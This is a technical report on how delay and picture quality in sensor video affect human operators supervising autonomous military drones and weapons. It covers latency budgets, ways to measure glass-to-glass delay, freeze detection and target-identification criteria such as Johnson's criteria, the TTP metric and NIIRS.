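# Display quality and delay of sensor data shown to operators supervising autonomous military systems

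## How an operator sees what an autonomous military system senses

Uncrewed military systems are aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and weapons that carry no crew. Some need a distant pilot for every movement. Others are partly autonomous. Once someone switches them on, they need no further steering to search an area, pick out a vehicle and follow it, or in some cases attack it. Almost all uncrewed systems still have a human supervisor, who is usually too far away to see the scene directly and relies on a screen.

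The operator sees a less detailed and slightly old version of what the system senses. Display quality is how much task-relevant detail the operator can extract from the display, given its resolution, contrast, noise, compression, frame rate (the number of new images each second) and layout. Picture delay is the time from an event in front of the sensor to its appearance on the operator's screen. Command delay is the time from the operator's input to the system's response, and the two delays together make up the round-trip delay. Display quality and delay matter most when the system is about to take an irreversible action, such as firing on a car, and the operator has to judge from the screen whether it should.

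### From scene to screen

Military engineers call this kind of video "motion imagery". The US Motion Imagery Standards Board, which develops the standards that American forces share with NATO, defines it as a time-ordered sequence of images made from sensed data, with some recognisable overlap between each image and the next. Visible-light and infrared cameras produce such images directly, but a computer has to convert data from radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into something a person can look at.

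The Range Commanders Council's *Digital Motion Imagery Compression Best Practices Guide* (2012), a manual for US military test ranges, describes how imagery loses detail both before and after light reaches the camera. Pockets of warmer and cooler air bend the light and blur distant objects, an effect more than ten times worse in visible light than in mid-wave infrared. Poor light requires longer exposures, which smear anything that moves, and makes noise more visible. Diffraction in the lens limits the finest detail that can pass, and the sensor then divides the image into pixels. The width of ground that one pixel covers is the ground sample distance. Sharpening software can make edges look crisper, but it cannot recover detail that the sensor never resolved, such as the characters on a number plate. The sensor adds little delay, roughly the time it takes to expose and read out one frame.

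Software on board then usually reduces the data, since the radio link cannot carry all of it. Binning merges each two-by-two block of pixels into one, leaving a quarter of the pixels. It saves less than three quarters of the bits, according to the Range Commanders Council, because the merged pixels contrast more sharply with their neighbours and so compress less well. Cropping keeps the detail but narrows the view. Many infrared sensors record 10 to 14 bits per pixel; rounding these down to 8 halves the stored data but can erase faint differences in a scene with both very bright and very dark areas. Lowering the frame rate discards information about motion. An operator who sees a soft or jerky picture cannot tell from the screen alone which of these settings caused it, or whether the air did.

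An autonomous system's target-finding software can work from the full sensor data with almost no delay. It may therefore choose a target using detail that the supervisor never receives, and before the supervisor's screen shows the same moment.

Compression removes the most data. It works because neighbouring pixels, and successive frames, are mostly alike. An encoder can begin by reducing colour detail, since the eye is less sensitive to colour than to brightness. The common 4:2:0 format keeps a brightness value for every pixel but only one pair of colour values for each block of four, which discards half of the original data. The widely used H.264 standard then stores some frames whole and describes others by their differences from neighbouring frames. P frames refer to earlier frames, while B frames refer to later ones as well. Using later frames saves a good deal of bandwidth, but the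 encoder has to hold a B frame until a later frame exists. At 30 frames a second, the first of two consecutive B frames has to wait at least two frame intervals, or 0.07 s. Because of this delay, the Range Commanders Council expects limited use of B frames on test ranges.

How much detail survives compression depends on the scene as well as the settings. Grass, trees and waves take many more bits to encode than open sky, so at a fixed bit rate the picture gets coarser when a camera turns from a road to a wood. With too few bits, H.264 produces visible blocks, while JPEG 2000, another standard in military use, produces ripples around edges.

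The data link carries video down and commands up, either by direct radio within line of sight or by satellite, as the textbook chapter *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency* describes. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 35,800 km above the equator, so a signal takes 0.24 s to travel up to it and back down, excluding any delay from equipment. *Human factors issues in UAV platform and sensor control*, an overview of studies for the Royal Netherlands Navy, attributes low resolution, low frame rates and a small field of view to the restricted data link. When the signal weakens, some encoders lower the frame rate, bit rate and resolution so that at least some video arrives in time. This keeps the delay fairly steady at the expense of picture quality; without such adjustment, data queue up and the delay grows. The trade magazine Uncrewed Systems Technology quotes a delay of 400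 ms for remote control with adaptive encoding. Variation in delay from one moment to the next is called jitter.

At the receiving end, a buffer usually holds the data briefly to even out jitter, which delays every frame slightly. The decoder then rebuilds the frames. If part of a frame was lost in transmission, the damage can spread to every frame that refers to it, until the next whole frame arrives. The screen draws the result at its next refresh, and if the layout shrinks the video to fit a small window, the image loses more pixels. Engineers can measure the total delay by filming a clock and comparing it with its image on the screen.

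### From screen to command

People miss much of what a video shows. *Motion Imagery Has Significant Post-Real-Time Value*, a 1999 briefing from a US imagery agency, cites British studies in which live viewing extracted only about 30% of the intelligence available in the footage. That figure is too old to use in a specification, since it dates from a time when many military video systems were still analogue. But it is a reason not to assume that operators take in everything on the screen.

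Some judgments need more detail than others. Detection is noticing that something is there, recognition is telling what class it belongs to, and identification is telling which type or individual it is. To decide whether a system should act, the operator also needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, sets out these three levels of situation awareness, following the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. Poor display quality mainly harms perception, as when the operator mistakes a van for a truck or misses the person beside it. Delay makes prediction harder because the operator must first work out the present position from a past one.

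The time operators need to make a judgment varies. *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments* (Southern, 2010) fitted log-normal curves to the times people took to identify targets and confirm weapon launches in an earlier experiment. In a log-normal distribution, most responses are fairly quick and a few take much longer, so a typical response time understates how long the slow cases take.

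Once the operator presses a key, the command travels back up the link. The command delay ends when the system has decoded the command, checked it and acted on it.

### Approving, stopping and steering

A human-in-the-loop system waits for a person's approval before it acts, while a human-on-the-loop system acts on its own unless a supervising person stops it. Ukraine uses both. According to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, Ukraine's Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, and people validate the targets. At that maximum rate, the platform identifies one asset every 50 seconds, day and night, and the article warns that exhausted staff may start approving targets without properly checking them. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone destroys incoming drones without a person's approval for each intercept.

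If the operator does nothing because they are unsure, distracted or cut off by a broken link, a human-in-the-loop system does not act, but a human-on-the-loop system goes ahead. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, draw a similar contrast between "management by consent" and "management by exception". They favour consent except where there is almost no time to respond, because it keeps operators engaged and makes them less likely to trust automation without checking it.

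Terms vary between authors, which can confuse comparisons between studies. Cowen and Williams use "on the loop" for a user who controls only the planning of the automation, and some aviation writers use "in the loop" for a pilot with hands on stick and throttle. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense [DoD], 2023) uses other categories. It defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system as one designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which limits how late a stop command can take effect. DoD's semi-autonomous category covers weapons meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It is wider than human-in-the-loop because it includes fire-and-forget missiles, which need no further approval after launch.

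In remote piloting, by contrast, a person steers continuously, watches the effect and corrects. DoD calls a platform remotely operated when an operator who is not on it actively controls it. *Human Factors of UAVs* reports that the Pioneer drone's operator could switch between manual, partly automated and fully automated flight. It notes that delay degrades manual control, while full automation can prevent an operator from intervening quickly. Chen, Haas and Barnes (2007), in *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots*, expected remote control to remain an important default mode even for autonomous systems. A supervisor may therefore have to take manual control at short notice.

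In most experiments on delay and picture quality, people either steer or watch video and report what they see. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) lists path deviation, collisions and speed as typical measures in delay research on mobile robots. None of these has an obvious equivalent for a supervisor who presses one button. Delay can make a driver oversteer, see the error late and oversteer again, whereas a supervisor gives a single answer, which delay can make wrong or too late. So a delay that ruins steering might be harmless when approving a strike on a parked vehicle, and a delay that drivers tolerate might be too long for stopping an interceptor. Results from video watching apply better to supervisors when they concern what people can make out in the picture, but a supervisor also sees a machine's recommendation and may simply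 agree with it.

Southern is an exception because that study examined supervision itself. In the simulation, one operator directed several uncrewed vehicles that planned their own tasks, while Southern delayed the messages passing through the network. The search for targets was largely unaffected. Tracking targets and destroying hostile ones got worse as delay grew, especially where the network had few connections, and Southern found no evidence that more frequent replanning by the operator helped. The operator in these runs was a computer model. It had reproduced human results from the earlier experiment, but it could not show how people would change their behaviour under delay, for instance by hesitating or by trusting the system less. Delaying messages between members of the network also differs from delaying a video picture.

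### The interface as the means of control

A remote supervisor's only contact with the system is through the interface, which Puscas calls the physical nexus between the two. The operator uses the interface to monitor what the system is doing and to deactivate or override it if something goes wrong. This matters most when earlier precautions have failed. A commander can restrict an autonomous weapon in advance, by type of target or by area, but if circumstances on the ground change, those restrictions may no longer fit, and someone has to notice the change and intervene.

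Puscas also borrows from the engineering literature a set of properties that the system and its interface should have: observability (the operator can see the system's status), predictability (the operator understands how it behaves) and directability (the operator can influence it). A blurred or late picture weakens observability, and a long command delay weakens directability even when the controls work well.

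Even with a good picture, operators may fail to control the system, because people cannot stay alert for hours while nothing happens. The more reliable the automation, the less ready they are to take over when it fails. In 2003 a US Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. According to Puscas, the displays were confusing and at times incorrect, and the operators had 10 seconds to veto the computer's solution, a role they lacked training for. Most video delays are much shorter than 10 seconds, so reducing the delay alone would have helped little. US policy calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, but Puscas cautions against reading this as a demand for simple screens, since many specialists think simplification merely hides complexity from the user.

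### A running example

In a hypothetical example, an uncrewed aircraft films a moving car. The aircraft's software has marked the car as a target, and an operator watches the video from a distant control station.

| Quantity | Value | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 4.5 m by 1.8 m, moving at 15 m/s | 54 km/h, an ordinary town speed |
| Picture | 1280 by 720 pixels | 921,600 pixels in each frame |
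| Ground sample distance | 0.10 m | The picture covers 128 m by 72 m; the car fills 45 by 18 pixels |
| Frame rate | 30 frames a second | The car moves 0.5 m, or 5 pixels, between frames |
| Link | 3 Mbit/s | About 100,000 bits for each frame |
| Picture delay | 1.0 s | The car is 15 m beyond its position on the screen |
| Command delay | 0.5 s | The car covers another 7.5 m before the system responds |

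*Leveraging the Motion Imagery Revolution*, another US imagery agency briefing from 1999, quotes a defence memo that chose this picture format because it gave the best image quality at the lowest practical bandwidth. In full colour, at 24 bits per pixel, the camera still produces 664 Mbit/s, so the encoder has to compress the video by a factor of about 220 to fit the link.

The aircraft has two modes. In human-in-the-loop mode, it keeps following the car and does nothing more until the operator approves. In human-on-the-loop mode, it acts against the car unless the operator stops it. Both modes use the same camera and link, and have the same delays.

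If the operator presses the key the instant the car appears at a junction on the screen, the real car is already 15 m past the junction. By the time the aircraft responds, the car is 22.5 m past it, or five car lengths. Each second the operator spends looking and thinking adds another 15 m.

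## Measuring the delay between sensor and screen

Video engineers call picture delay "glass-to-glass latency" because it runs from the glass of the camera lens to the glass of the screen. In the running example it is 1.0 s. This delay builds up over about ten stages, often supplied by different companies, so anyone specifying the display needs a delay budget that lists the time for each stage.

### Where the time goes

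Part of the delay occurs in the camera. It collects light for one frame at a time, so an event early in a frame must wait until the frame ends. At 30 frames a second, this wait is up to 33 ms and averages 17 ms. The camera then reads out the frame. Uncrewed Systems Technology puts capture at about 15 ms for a 60 Hz signal, close to one frame interval. In *TeleMultiStream*, Lv, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured 33 ms for reading frames from a 30 Hz camera, also one interval.

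Encoding time depends heavily on settings. Lv and colleagues sent video from robot cameras to an operator's headset over a wired network. With default power management, the robot's video hardware took 20 ms to convert and compress a frame of 2560 by 720 pixels. When the hardware was fixed at top speed, this took 4 ms. At 60 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 17 ms, so the default setting could not keep up, and frames queued for another 8 ms before encoding began. At top speed, the queue almost disappeared. A larger frame, 3840 by 1080 pixels, took 31 ms at the default setting.

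The compressed frames then queue for the link. A frame in the example averages 100,000 bits, which take 33 ms to send at 3 Mbit/s. A frame stored whole might be four times that size and take 133 ms, delaying the frames behind it.

A geostationary satellite then adds 0.24 s. The video usually also crosses a ground network between the satellite station and the operator. Light takes about 50 ms to travel 10,000 km through optical fibre, and each router or video server on the way adds more delay.

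Repairing lost data also adds delay. With forward error correction, the sender adds extra data that the receiver can use to rebuild missing packets, but the receiver may have to wait for the rest of a group of packets first. With retransmission, the receiver requests the missing packet again, and over a geostationary satellite the request and reply together take at least 0.48 s.

Frames wait in the control station's receiver buffer before decoding. Lv and colleagues measured 6 to 10 ms for decoding and about 2 ms more for passing the frame on and drawing it. A 60 Hz screen refreshes every 17 ms, so a finished frame waits another 8 ms on average.

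### A budget for the example

The budget below assumes that the example aircraft sends its video through a geostationary satellite.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure and readout | 50 ms | Calculation: half a frame interval of waiting, one interval of readout |
| Encoding | 20 ms | Measurement: Lv and colleagues, default hardware setting |
| Queueing for the link | 140 ms | Assumption |
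| Transmission | 33 ms | Calculation: 100,000 bits at 3 Mbit/s |
| Satellite | 240 ms | Calculation: distance up and down |
| Ground relays | 150 ms | Assumption |
| Error correction or retransmission | 150 ms | Assumption |
| Receiver buffer | 200 ms | Assumption |
| Decoding and drawing | 9 ms | Measurement: Lv and colleagues |
| Screen refresh | 8 ms | Calculation: half a refresh interval at 60 Hz |
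| **Total** | **1,000 ms** | |

Of the 1.0 s total delay, 640 ms is assumed and only 29 ms was measured. The assumed values are placeholders chosen to bring the total to 1.0 s, so a buyer should ask the supplier to measure those four stages first. Those stages also offer the largest savings. Running the encoder at top speed would save 16 ms, which is worthwhile in a wired system with a total delay of 80 ms but is under 2% of the delay here. Halving the receiver buffer would save 100 ms, but more frames would arrive too late to be shown on schedule.

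The average delays of the stages add up to the average total delay, but the same is not true of the 95th percentile, the delay that 95% of frames stay within. If the stages varied independently, they would rarely all be slow at once, and adding their 95th percentiles would overstate the 95th percentile of the total. In practice, a weak signal can lengthen the queue and trigger retransmissions at the same time, so only a measurement of the whole path shows how slow stages combine.

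### Typical delays by type of link

For aircraft flown by satellite, most published delay figures cover one direction of the link and exclude the camera and the screen. Thirtyacre (2022), in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, gives 0.25 to 1.0 s, citing F. C. de Vries's 2005 report *UAVs and Control Delays* for the Dutch research institute TNO. In a study of voice delay, NASA (2022) quotes more recent industry estimates near the top of that range and warns that delays in practice can be longer. Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues (2022) add a figure for long satellite links in the accompanying paper.

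Research on ground vehicles more often covers the whole path from sensor to screen. For *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), Cauchi, Solida and colleagues drove a car around Modena while sending every video packet over both 5G and short-range roadside radio. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured the camera-to-screen delay for another remotely driven vehicle.

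| Link | Delay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wired local network | 60–116 ms; 280 ms for a very large picture | Scene to headset, medians (Lv and colleagues) |
| Roadside radio | 152–163 ms | Laboratory camera-to-screen delay plus typical radio delay (Cauchi and colleagues) |
| 5G | 168–180 ms | The same laboratory delay plus typical 5G delay (Cauchi and colleagues) |
| 5G | 202 ms | Scene to screen, mean (*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*) |
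| Ground-based radio link to aircraft | About 400 ms | One way, industry estimate (NASA) |
| Satellite link to aircraft | 250–1,000 ms | One way (Thirtyacre) |
| Satellite link to aircraft | About 900 ms | One way, industry estimate (NASA) |
| Long satellite link to aircraft | 2,000 ms | One way, estimate (Hayashi and colleagues) |

The lowest satellite figure, 250 ms, is only about 10 ms longer than the signal takes to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down. It therefore cannot include the delays added by a camera, an encoder and a screen. A specification that used 250 ms as the delay from sensor to screen would be impossible to meet.

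The Modena totals in the table also call for caution because they combine two different set-ups. Cauchi and colleagues measured the 150 to 160 ms of camera and screen delay in a laboratory using H.264, whereas the car on the road sent Motion JPEG, which compresses each frame separately. According to the same paper, the typical target for remote driving systems is 100 to 150 ms, which these totals exceed.

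The US military has long avoided satellite delay during take-off and landing. SatNews (2009) reported a two-second delay for Reaper drones controlled from the other side of the world, but did not say whether this was one-way or round-trip. According to AFCENT, the US Air Force command for the Middle East, local crews launch and recover Predators by line-of-sight radio, and a crew in the United States flies the mission in between. The radio reaches only about 170 miles from the base, according to *Drone, Inc*, a report by the campaign group CorpWatch.

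Satellites in low orbit shorten the signal's path. The manufacturer GA-ASI says that such a link "significantly" reduced latency in early tests on an MQ-9A, but gives no figure. A signal takes 8 ms to travel straight up to a satellite at 1,200 km and back down. With the other stages unchanged, that would cut the picture delay in the example budget to about 0.77 s.

Armed ground robots have tighter targets. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Killer Robots* quotes a US Army engineer whose team aimed for a video delay of at most 250 ms, but it does not report whether they achieved this. Small drones need separate measurements. Uncrewed Systems Technology gives capture and encoding times that total 20 to 25 ms, excluding delays from the radio, receiver and screen.

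### Measuring the whole path

The simplest method is to film a running clock together with its image on the operator's screen and compare the two times. It requires no access to the software and includes the delay from every stage between sensor and screen. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* used this method with a clock display and a filming camera that each ran at 60 Hz, which alone could make a reading wrong by 17 ms. Such an error hardly matters when the delay is 1.0 s. A bigger problem is that someone has to read the times off the film by hand and is unlikely to read enough of them to catch rare long delays.

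The clock and the screen must also be in the same place, unless testers put synchronised clocks at both the sensor and the screen. To test a satellite-controlled aircraft with a single clock, they can park the aircraft beside a control station and still route its video through the satellite.

Bachhuber and Steinbach (2015), in *A System for High Precision Glass-to-Glass Delay Measurements in Video Communication*, automated the measurement by placing a small light in front of the camera and a light sensor on the screen where the light's image would appear. A microcontroller switched the light on and timed how long the sensor took to respond, to within 0.5 ms. The set-up consisted of a camera, a computer and a 60 Hz screen. Even without a network, the delay at 25 frames a second ranged from 24.8 to 78.7 ms, with a mean of 50.4 ms.

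Most of that spread came from the timing of the frames. Bachhuber and Steinbach modelled the total delay as

T = T(camera) + T(processing) + T(screen)

where processing takes a fixed time, the wait for the camera varies evenly over one frame interval, and the wait for the screen varies evenly over one refresh interval. The longest delay should then exceed the shortest by 40 + 16.7 = 56.7 ms, and they measured 53.9 ms. For the example's 30 frames a second the same sum gives 50 ms. Any single reading could be off by that much even if the link were perfectly steady.

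Bachhuber and Steinbach switched the light on at random intervals to sample the whole spread of delays, because regular intervals gave strongly correlated readings. Cauchi and colleagues switched theirs on every two seconds, which may partly explain why most of their readings fell within a band only 10 ms wide.

A blinking light is also very easy to encode. Aerial video of moving trees contains far more data than video of a laboratory bench, so its frames wait longer in the queue. The test should therefore use the busiest scene the operator will have to judge, sent over the real link.

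### Timing the stages with timestamps

Engineers find which stage is slow by attaching a number and a timestamp to each frame and comparing the timestamp with a clock further along the path. A filmed clock or a light sensor cannot identify the slow stage. Lv and colleagues put this information in a part of the H.264 stream reserved for extra data, so the picture did not change. Some of their timed intervals overlapped, and they warn against adding those together because that would count the same work twice.

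Timestamps don't measure any delay before the first one is recorded or after the last. In Lv and colleagues' system, the first timestamp was recorded when the camera software delivered a frame, so the measurement left out exposure and readout. The last was recorded when the headset software submitted the frame for display, before the headset had combined the images and lit the screen. Lv and colleagues therefore used an external camera to measure the total delay.

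The measured delay can be much shorter than the actual delay. If the example system wrote a timestamp after readout and read it when the frame entered the receiver buffer, it would miss 50 ms at the start and 217 ms at the end, and report a delay of 733 ms instead of 1,000 ms. The car travels 4 m, almost its own length, in the missing 267 ms. A supplier's delay figure is therefore of little use unless the supplier also states where timing started and stopped.

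Timestamps from two machines also require their clocks to agree. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 1.7 s in a day, more than the whole delay in the example. Lv and colleagues estimated the difference between the headset's clock and the robot's by exchanging messages:

difference = T(robot) − (t₀ + t₁) / 2

Here t₀ and t₁ are the headset's clock readings when it sent a request and received the reply, and T(robot) is the robot's clock reading in that reply. The formula assumes that both messages took equally long. If one took 0.3 s and the other 0.5 s, the estimate would be wrong by 0.1 s, and the result would not reveal the error. Satellite navigation receivers at both ends make this assumption unnecessary, unless they are jammed.

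With synchronised clocks, testers can measure picture delay and command delay separately. Halving the round-trip delay gives wrong values when the two differ; in the example, it would give 0.75 s each way instead of the true 1.0 s and 0.5 s. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) added up to 225 ms to the video and up to 100 ms to the commands in a remote driving experiment. It then compared one-way delays with and without the additions to check that the equipment had added the intended delays. Thirtyacre's flight simulator inserted one combined delay between the pilot's controls and the software, so its results cannot distinguish picture delay from command delay.

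### Why the mean misleads

Suppose 90% of frames reach the screen in 0.8 s, 8% take 2.0 s and 2% take 6.0 s. The mean delay is 1.0 s, as in the example, but the 95th percentile is 2.0 s and the 99th is 6.0 s. After 6.0 s, the car is 90 m beyond its position on the screen. An operator who has learned to allow for a one-second delay has no warning of which frames are older than that.

Published results often leave out these slow cases. Lv and colleagues calculate their medians from the narrowest range that contains at least 80% of the readings, which can exclude the longest delays. For one three-camera test, they report a median of 88 ms, but individual readings reached 118 ms. They also publish the full range, but their 802 readings are spread over 13 conditions, with too few in each to estimate a 99th percentile. Neither Cauchi and colleagues nor Bachhuber and Steinbach report 95th or 99th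 percentiles. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* gives a standard deviation of 32 ms, which would put the 99th percentile near 276 ms if the delays followed a bell curve, but network delays usually have a longer tail.

A percentile doesn't show how long delays are distributed over time. A system can exceed its 95th percentile for three minutes in every hour, and those minutes may come all at once. Jitter needs a stated definition, because some engineers use the standard deviation of the delay and others use the change in delay from one frame to the next. The point of measurement also matters, because jitter measured before the receiver buffer describes the link, and jitter measured after it describes what the operator sees.

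A percentage is not enough to describe dropped frames, because the effect also depends on how the losses are grouped. At 30 frames a second, losing one frame in every hundred leaves brief gaps that an operator may not notice. Losing 30 in a row every 100 seconds is also a 1% loss, but it freezes the picture for a second. Packet loss figures can also understate the damage to the picture, since one lost packet can leave a whole frame incomplete. Cauchi and colleagues found that 5G delivered only about 90% of packets in some dense streets. A frame in the example fills about nine packets, so at that rate, if losses were random, only 39% of frames would arrive complete without repair.

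Frames that never arrive have no recorded delay, so delay statistics can miss a freeze. A better measure is the age of the picture, which is the current time minus the time when the camera captured the frame on the screen. The age grows by one second every second during a freeze, so if the example's picture freezes for 4 s, its age rises from 1.0 s to 5.0 s. If that happens once in ten minutes, the mean age rises only to 1.01 s, and the 99th percentile stays at 1.0 s because the freeze takes up less than 1% of the time. A test report should therefore also state the number of freezes and the length of the longest one.

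A link specification that covers only delay is incomplete. *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Communication Loss* (2025) combines three measures: how long an exchange takes, whether the link is available when needed, and whether it stays up until the exchange is complete.

### Telling a frozen picture from a quiet scene

In the example, the aircraft's camera follows the car, so the car stays near the middle of the screen while the road moves past behind it. If the picture freezes, the road stops moving on the screen, and the operator sees what looks like a parked car on an empty street. The real car is still moving at 15 m/s, and somebody may have walked into the camera's view.

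A frame counter that advances with each new image shows whether the picture has frozen, since the number stops when the picture does. The number must come from the camera, because a clock drawn by the control station keeps running over a frozen picture, and a counter added by the encoder keeps running if the camera hangs and delivers the same image repeatedly. If the number is sent separately from the image, the display must show the number for the frame on screen, which may be older than the latest frame to arrive.

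A counter does not reveal a steady delay, because it still advances smoothly when the picture is ten seconds old. The operator also needs to see either the capture time beside the current time or the picture's age in seconds. When Lv and colleagues' software cannot match a frame to its timestamp, it marks the delay as unavailable instead of recording zero. An operator's display should do the same, since a zero would make an old picture look current.

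*Ruggedized remote control display latency and loss of signal detection* (2023), a US patent, describes a controller that warns the operator when the gap between frames exceeds a limit, set anywhere from 50 ms to 10 s. In the example, a 50 ms limit would set off the alarm at every dropped frame, because one missing frame leaves a gap of 67 ms. With a 10 s limit, the car could travel 150 m, more than the width of the whole picture, before the warning. An alarm based only on gaps would also miss video that arrives regularly but late, whereas one based on the picture's age would catch both faults.

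## Rating whether the picture shows enough detail

A picture can reach the operator quickly and still show too little detail for the operator to make a decision. Engineers can check for this with prediction formulas or rating scales. The formulas use the target's size and the sensor's properties to estimate how often a trained viewer will judge correctly. The scales grade an existing image by the hardest task an analyst could do with it.

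| Method | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson's criteria | Target size, resolution, type of judgment | Probability of a correct judgment |
| Targeting Task Performance metric | Target size, distance and contrast; blur and noise; screen brightness; the eye's sensitivity; difficulty of the task | Probability of a correct judgment |
| National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS) | A still image and a trained analyst | A level from 0 to 9 |
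| Video NIIRS | A video clip and a trained analyst | A level from 3 to 11 |

### Johnson's criteria

John Johnson, of a US Army laboratory at Fort Belvoir, published the criteria in 1958. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) describes the experiment. Johnson moved a target away until trained observers, looking through an image intensifier, could barely detect it. At the same distance, he then showed them a pattern of dark and light bars with the same contrast as the target, and made the bars finer until the observers could barely tell them apart. The criterion for detection was the number of cycles (each a dark bar and a light bar) that fitted across the target's smallest dimension. Johnson found the criteria for recognition and identification in the same way.

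The nine targets were seven vehicles, a howitzer and a standing soldier. On average, detection took 1.0 cycle, recognition 4.0 and identification 6.4. In 1974 Johnson and Walter Lawson redefined these values as the cycles needed for 50% success, and lowered recognition to 3.0. For other success rates, the usual formula is

P = r^E / (1 + r^E), where r = N/N50 and E = 2.7 + 0.7r

N is the number of cycles across the target, and N50 is the number needed for a 50% success rate. Leachtenauer's *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited* (2003) gives the same formula and the same 6.4 cycles for identification. *Structured Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2018) applies the formula to drone images by counting pixels.

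Later Army models define a target's size as the square root of its area in the sensor's view. From above, the example car covers 4.5 × 1.8 = 8.1 m², so its size is 2.85 m. A cycle needs at least two pixels, one for each bar, so at a ground sample distance of 0.10 m the car is 28.5 pixels or 14.2 cycles across. This gives r = 14.2/6.4 = 2.22, E = 4.26 and r^E = 30, so the probability of identification is 30/31, or 0.97. At 0.20 m per pixel, the car is 7.1 cycles across and the probability falls to 0.59.

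These are best cases, because Johnson counted bars that observers could see, and blur, noise or compression can hide bars that the pixels are fine enough to record. Identification here means naming the type of vehicle, but the operator may need to know whether it is a particular car, which could depend on seeing a dent or a number plate.

### How far the assumptions change the answer

The calculation above combines two versions of the criteria. Johnson measured the 6.4 cycles across the smallest dimension, and according to Leachtenauer the matching figure for the square root of the area is 6.0. Authors also use different exponents, and some use a fixed 1.73. The table shows how these choices affect the result for the car.

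| Assumption | Probability at 0.10 m per pixel | Probability at 0.20 m per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 cycles, square root of area | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| 6.0 cycles, square root of area | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 6.4 cycles, square root of area, exponent 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 6.4 cycles, width of car | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 13 cycles, width of car | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The 13 cycles in the last row come from an experiment with vehicles seen from directly above. Viewers can identify many vehicles from the side by their outline, but most vehicles look rectangular from above, so viewers have to rely on smaller details. Hollanda, Scott and Harabedian found that viewers needed 30 scan lines across the smaller dimension for tanks, and at least 45 for trucks and engineering vehicles. Leachtenauer converts the larger requirement to 26 lines, or about 13 cycles, for 50% success. Cameras on uncrewed aircraft often point steeply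 down, so a buyer should not rely on 0.97 without a test from that angle.

The result also depends on what else the target might be. Leachtenauer reanalysed two studies in which trained observers identified 12 military vehicles from several sides. On average, they needed between 7.5 and 11.5 cycles to succeed 50% of the time. In visible light, the T-55 tank required 18, more than the example car has, and observers often mistook it for the similar T-62 and T-72. The M113 personnel carrier required fewer than 6.7. Leachtenauer concludes that viewers identify an object by the features that distinguish it from the alternatives. Each such feature must be at least one line wide in the image, or two where the pixel grid might miss it. Whoever specifies a display should therefore list the objects an operator could confuse and measure the features that distinguish them.

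Johnson's averages are uncertain. The published spread of 1.5 cycles either side of 6.4 means that the probability at 0.20 m per pixel, which is 0.59 at the average, could be anywhere between 0.41 and 0.80. Donohue points out that Johnson published no raw data and did not describe the observers' experience. The criteria also ignore time limits, which is a serious gap for an operator with a few seconds to stop an attack. More than half a century later, *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (2015), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, found little testing of how much viewers differ.

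### The Targeting Task Performance metric

Johnson's criteria depend only on the finest pattern that a viewer can resolve. Two pictures with the same limit can still differ in how clearly they show coarser detail. In *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004) call the criteria "fundamentally flawed" for this reason. For instance, the criteria cannot predict the benefit of sharpening edges, and they tend to overestimate how well viewers acquire targets in noisy pictures.

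The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) metric adds up how far the target's contrast exceeds the minimum visible contrast at each level of detail:

TTP = ∫ √(C / CTF(ξ)) dξ

C is the target's contrast with its background, and ξ is the fineness of the detail, in cycles per unit of viewing angle. CTF(ξ) is the lowest contrast that a viewer can see at that fineness through the sensor and screen, so it depends on blur, noise, screen brightness and the limits of the eye. The sum includes only detail for which C is greater than CTF(ξ). Multiplying TTP by the target's size and dividing by its distance gives V, which replaces Johnson's N. The probability formula has the same form as before, with V/V50 in place of r and an exponent of 1.51 + 0.24(V/V50).

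This curve rises more slowly than Johnson's. At twice the requirement for 50% success, the TTP formula gives a probability of 0.80, compared with 0.94 for Johnson's. The two formulas also count cycles on different scales. *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* equates one Johnson cycle to 2.7 TTP cycles for recognition and identification. A requirement of 6.0 Johnson cycles therefore becomes about 16 TTP cycles, and entering 6.0 as V50 would give a far too optimistic result.

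In *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004) tested the metric on people identifying targets in visible and thermal images that varied in blur, noise, sharpening and coarseness of sampling. TTP predicted the results better than Johnson's criteria did. Both methods remain in use, and Somerville (2023) describes them side by side in the US Army's NV-IPM model.

TTP still requires a V50 for each task, which has to be measured in tests with people. It also describes a single image rather than a video. The BYU MAGICC Lab's *Tactical Seeability* project extended TTP to drone footage by accounting for motion blur and the object's position in the frame.

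Researchers often rescale test results so that 0 means pure guessing and 1 means the best that trained observers manage, commonly 90% correct. The predicted probabilities therefore do not always equal the share of answers that viewers get right. With nine possible answers, a prediction of 0.80 on this scale means that viewers are right 74% of the time.

### Interpretability scales

According to *National imagery interpretability rating scales (NIIRS)* (1997), US imagery agencies developed NIIRS because resolution and other simple physical measures did not adequately predict how useful an image would be. An analyst compares an image with a list of tasks and assigns the level of the hardest tasks it would support.

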